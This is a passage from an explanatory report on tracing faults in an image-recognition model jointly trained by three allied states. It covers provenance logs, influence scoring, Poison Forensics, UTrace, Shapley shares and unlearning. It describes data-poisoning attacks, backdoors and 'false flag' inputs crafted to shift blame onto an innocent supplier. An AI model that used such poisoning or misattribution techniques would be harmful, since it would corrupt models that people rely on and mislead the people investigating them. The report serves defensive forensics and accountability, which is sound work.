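After the strike, the investigator fingerprints the model file on A's drone and finds the matching release entry. That entry leads to the test, which included hardly any ambulances, and to the aggregation, which combined updates from all three states. C's update leads to the images and label guide C used. Comparing these records with the spring entries shows that C's image set has changed since then. C's new images are therefore a sensible place to start looking, but they are only a lead, because A and B may have added images too.

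The release entry also shows that B received the same version, so B can stop using it that day.

### Bills of materials and official guidance

Barclay and colleagues borrow a distinction from manufacturing between a bill of materials, which might list six bolts of a certain size, and a bill of lots, which identifies the batch those bolts came from. For the shared model, a bill of materials would list a base model, three partners' models and a combining algorithm. An investigator needs the bill of lots, because it identifies the particular update that C sent in September and the image archive used to produce it. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for AI models and datasets. Partners could use either, but would have to fill in a new bill after each round.

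All three AUKUS governments have endorsed this kind of record-keeping in general terms. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends hashes, signatures that future quantum computers could not forge, and a signed append-only ledger of changes to the data. Under the guidance, whoever revises the data should sign the revision. If someone crops or flips a picture for permanent use, the database should store the result as a new entry.

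The guidance also advises organisations to consider requiring a formal certificate that outside data contains no known compromised material. It is aimed at defence contractors and owners of national security systems, among others, but its best practices are not binding.

### Who keeps the log, and what stays out of it

If A alone kept the log, it could rewrite the whole chain or show B and C different versions. The NSA and its partner agencies want a ledger that no single party can manipulate undetected. The simplest way is for each state to keep a full copy and sign the latest fingerprint, a short string of characters, after every round. B and C can then compare fingerprints to detect tampering by A.

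Barclay and colleagues suggest a blockchain, a log that many computers hold jointly, partly because a public one would outlast the project. Three governments that know each other have little need for a blockchain, and a public log would show outsiders how often the allies retrain. Even a private log would omit any event that nobody entered, so the aggregator's software should reject any update without a complete set of entries.

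Secrecy rules would keep the images out of the log, along with the places and sensors they came from, the labellers' names, and probably the test results for sensitive vehicles. Under the guidance, an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. The partners might well treat test results the same way. A log that contains only fingerprints is easier to share.

Fingerprints can still reveal short texts. Suppose C logs the hash of "400 images of radar type X". A could hash "100 images", "200 images" and so on until one matched. C can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and keeping the number secret until an inquiry needs it.

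The files stay in national archives, and keeping a log does not oblige any state to open them. An agreement should therefore set how long each state must keep its files. If C loses its images, the log will prove that C once had a particular set, but not what the images showed.

### Estimating a contribution's influence

The log narrows the search to a few updates. An influence estimate then indicates how much each one pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer.

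Suppose the aggregator saved the model and the three updates from each round. The investigator gives a saved model the picture from the strike with the label "military truck", and calculates how steeply the model's error for that label rises when a parameter goes up. A low error would mean that the model was confident in the wrong answer. Leaving out the size of the training step, each partner's score for one parameter is

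```
score = − (slope of the error) × (partner's change to the parameter)
```

and the investigator adds up the scores for all parameters and saved rounds. In the original example, raising the parameter makes the model more likely to recognise an ambulance, so it raises the error for "military truck". If the slope is 0.5, the scores are

```
A:  −0.5 × (+0.2)  =  −0.10
B:  −0.5 × (+0.1)  =  −0.05
C:  −0.5 × (−1.0)  =  +0.50
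```

C is the only partner whose update made the wrong answer more likely.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) use this scoring method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, but they noticed that it can implicate honest participants. A partner that trains on many correctly labelled pictures of trucks makes the model slightly more likely to label almost any picture "truck", so it scores high too. The researchers therefore calculate a second score for a random image with the same label. An honest partner with many truck pictures scores high on both, while a saboteur scores high mainly on the picture from the incident.

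In tests on five datasets with three kinds of attack, the method correctly sorted 95 to 100 percent of participants into malicious and honest. The tests had 40 or 100 participants, a fifth of them malicious. The sorting step only detects groups of at least seven, so it cannot work with three states. An investigator could still compare three pairs of scores by eye, but would have no tested threshold for deciding that a score is too high.

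Storage is a minor obstacle. Saving 150 rounds for 100 participants took about 15 gigabytes with a small image model, so three partners would need well under one gigabyte for the same model. The bigger problem is that the archive would contain C's individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to hide. Jia and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the server. Allies could encrypt the archive and split the key among themselves so that no state can open it alone.

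An investigator could also compare C's updates with its earlier ones. In *FLTracer*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) look for participants whose behaviour changes from one round to the next. They found that earlier detection methods worked only against particular attacks and that most raised many false alarms, especially when participants' data differed. Comparing C with itself avoids some of those false alarms, but C's updates would also change if it had just added its first winter photographs to its training data.

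### Finding the corrupt images

If the partners pool their data, an investigator can look for the individual images that caused a wrong answer. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that starts with all the training data and rules out images that didn't contribute to the error. The program divides the images into two clusters according to how they affect the model's parameters. It then adjusts a copy of the model to forget one cluster and checks the wrong answer again. If the model is still at least as confident in that answer, the program rules out the forgotten cluster and divides the remaining images. It stops when it can rule out no more.

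The team tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each. At least 98.4 percent of the examples the program flagged were corrupt, and it found at least 96.8 percent of the corrupt ones. A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours. If the lowest rates applied to C's 600 images, the program would flag about 590 images, of which 581 would be wrongly labelled and nine would not.

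Searching for groups of examples made a large difference. The classic influence function, which estimates the effect of removing one example at a time, scored below 69 percent on both measures in one of the easier tests. On a larger dataset, it had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs. Shan and colleagues explain that poisoned examples affect the model as a group. Removing one of C's 600 ambulances would hardly change the model, because 599 would remain.

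The program needs all the training data, which federated learning is meant to keep apart. An attacker might also craft an input that makes the search point to an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues call this a "false flag" attack, and say that nobody should assign blame without provenance records and a person to confirm the result. C could reasonably insist on both.

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) covers a case closer to the allies' situation, in which several data owners train a model through encrypted computation, so nobody sees anyone else's data. For each owner, the method scores every training example by how strongly it is linked to the model's wrong answer, then averages the scores of only the most suspicious examples, 32 in the main tests. If it averaged C's whole set, the 9,400 good labels could hide the effect of the 600 bad ones.

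Rose and colleagues simulated ten owners, of whom one to four were corrupt, and compared their method with one that approximately removes each owner's data in turn. In an attack that mislabelled one subgroup of pictures, which is similar to C's mistake, they got these results:

| Corrupt owners | Found by removing one owner at a time | Found by UTrace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 72% |
| 2 | 55% | 63% |
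| 3 | 20% | 47% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 24% |

Removal works better when only one owner is at fault. When several are, removing one owner's data leaves the others' bad examples in place, and the error remains. Even with four corrupt owners, UTrace nearly always ranked them above the innocent ones, although most scored too low to be accused. Three allies might need only a ranking to decide whose images to inspect first. Both methods did poorly against attacks that alter pictures slightly and leave the labels correct.

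Encryption makes preparing for traces slow. On a set of small photographs, preparation took 374 hours with the faster protocol and 1,372 hours with one that also protects against computers that don't follow its rules. Each trace then took at most a few minutes on a fast network.

### Training again without a partner

The most direct test is to repeat the training without C and measure the difference. To do this for every combination of partners, suppose that the fault is milder than the 30 percent used earlier, and that the models mistake these shares of ambulances for trucks:

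| Partners in the training | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2% |
| A | 2% |
| B | 2% |
| C | 20% |
| A and B | 2% |
| A and C | 8% |
| B and C | 12% |
| A, B and C | 6% |

Leaving out C lowers the error from 6 to 2 percent, so including C adds 4 points. Leaving out A raises the error from 6 to 12 percent, and leaving out B raises it from 6 to 8, so including A removes 6 points and including B removes 2. For most purposes, the partners need no further runs. The run without C is the most useful, and it requires nothing from C.

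These three effects sum to −4, but the error rose by 4 points, from 2 to 6 percent. The sum differs from the rise because the partners' contributions interact. C's bad labels do great damage alone, but much less when A's correctly labelled ambulances counteract them.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, solves this. Imagine the partners joining one at a time, and record how much the error changes when each arrives. Then average over every possible order:

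| Order of joining | A's effect | B's effect | C's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | −2 | +6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| B, C, A | −6 | 0 | +10 |
| C, A, B | −12 | −2 | +18 |
| C, B, A | −6 | −8 | +18 |
| **Average** | **−4** | **−2** | **+10** |

The shares now add up to the 4-point rise. The method also handles a fault that two partners share. Suppose B and C had both bought the same mislabelled pictures, and either set alone was enough to raise the error from 2 to 6 percent. Removing only one of them would leave the error at 6 percent, so both would look innocent, but their Shapley shares would be +2 points each.

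The number of training runs roughly doubles with each new partner. Three partners need seven runs besides the base model, five need 31, and ten need 1,023. The AUKUS partners say they can adapt a model in ten hours. If each run took that long, three partners would need about three days of computing and ten would need about 14 months. NATO's 32 members would need more than 4 billion runs. A larger alliance could instead estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders. Small shares are uncertain even with every run completed, because training runs differ by chance and a rate of 6 percent on 738 test pictures could be off by about 1.7 points either way. C would also have to take part in four of the seven runs, and it might refuse.

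### Why a causal share is not legal fault

C's share is 250 percent of the rise, so the partners can't use it directly to divide a bill. More fundamentally, the calculation includes only what the partners chose to vary and measure, which leaves out the company that supplied the base model, the aggregator that set the weights and the officer who approved the release. A's share of −4 means that its images made the model better at recognising ambulances, but A can't use that as a defence to the charge that it failed to test the model or check the target.

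A partner can also have a positive share without having done anything wrong. Suppose C had correctly labelled thousands of white military trucks. Those pictures might make the model mistake some ambulances for trucks, and C would get a positive share for accurate work. If C did mislabel its ambulances, its share would be +10 whether the cause was mud, haste or an order from its government.

A court would still need a rule that C broke, and evidence of what C knew.

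### When a partner withdraws

C might leave the programme after the strike, or the others might ask it to go. Ending its future contributions is easy, but its past ones are spread through the parameters, and subtracting C's old updates does not exactly remove their effect. In the original example, C's weighted update moved the parameter by −0.10 and left it at +0.05. Undoing that step gives +0.15. If C had never taken part, A and B would have had weights of two-thirds and one-third, and the average would have been about +0.17. The difference is small after one round, but A and B began every later round from a model that C had changed.

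Machine unlearning methods aim to remove the effect of some training data without retraining the model from scratch. Versions with strong mathematical guarantees need a lot of computing, and Shan and colleagues note that they quickly get worse as the amount of data to forget grows, so they are poorly suited to removing 10,000 images. Faster versions adjust the finished model until it no longer gives confident answers on the unwanted examples. Shan and colleagues use one of these to find corrupt data, where an approximation is good enough. Rose and colleagues found that such approximations differ considerably from real removal, and that an attacker can exploit the difference.

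The partners can test a removal by measuring whether the ambulance error has fallen and whether accuracy on other vehicles has not dropped. They can also run a membership test, in which a program tries to tell from the model's answers whether a given image was in the training data. It would be a bad sign if the model became unsure about all of C's pictures, because a model that had never seen them would still recognise most of C's trucks. The best comparison is a model trained without C's data, but partners who have one no longer need the unlearned version. None of these tests can rule out a backdoor.

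Unlearning also doesn't take back what C has already handed over. A and B still have every earlier version of the model, and perhaps an archive of C's updates. C may want all of this deleted to protect its secrets, while the investigator needs it to trace the fault. The partners should settle this before C joins, for instance by agreeing to seal the archive for a fixed number of years. They could keep a log of fingerprints even if the files are deleted, but nobody could then compare its entries with the originals.

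On the day after the strike, A and B should go back to the spring version. They have already tested it, their lawyers have reviewed it, and according to the log, it was trained before C's ambulance data was added. They must also withdraw anything built on the autumn version, such as a national version that B fine-tuned. They will lose whatever the model learned over the summer, and the rollback helps only if the fault began after spring. If C had contributed bad data from the start, the last safe version might be the base model.

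They can then retrain from the spring version. In one experiment by Jia and colleagues, retraining without the participants their method had flagged cut an attack's success rate from 17.4 to 5.6 percent, and accuracy rose from 81.9 to 82.8 percent. The method had missed a tenth of the malicious participants, which may explain why the attack still sometimes succeeded.

If C sabotaged the model, A and B should retrain it without any of C's data. If C's staff made an honest mistake, A and B would do better to correct the 600 labels and keep C in the training, because C may be the only partner with pictures of snow.
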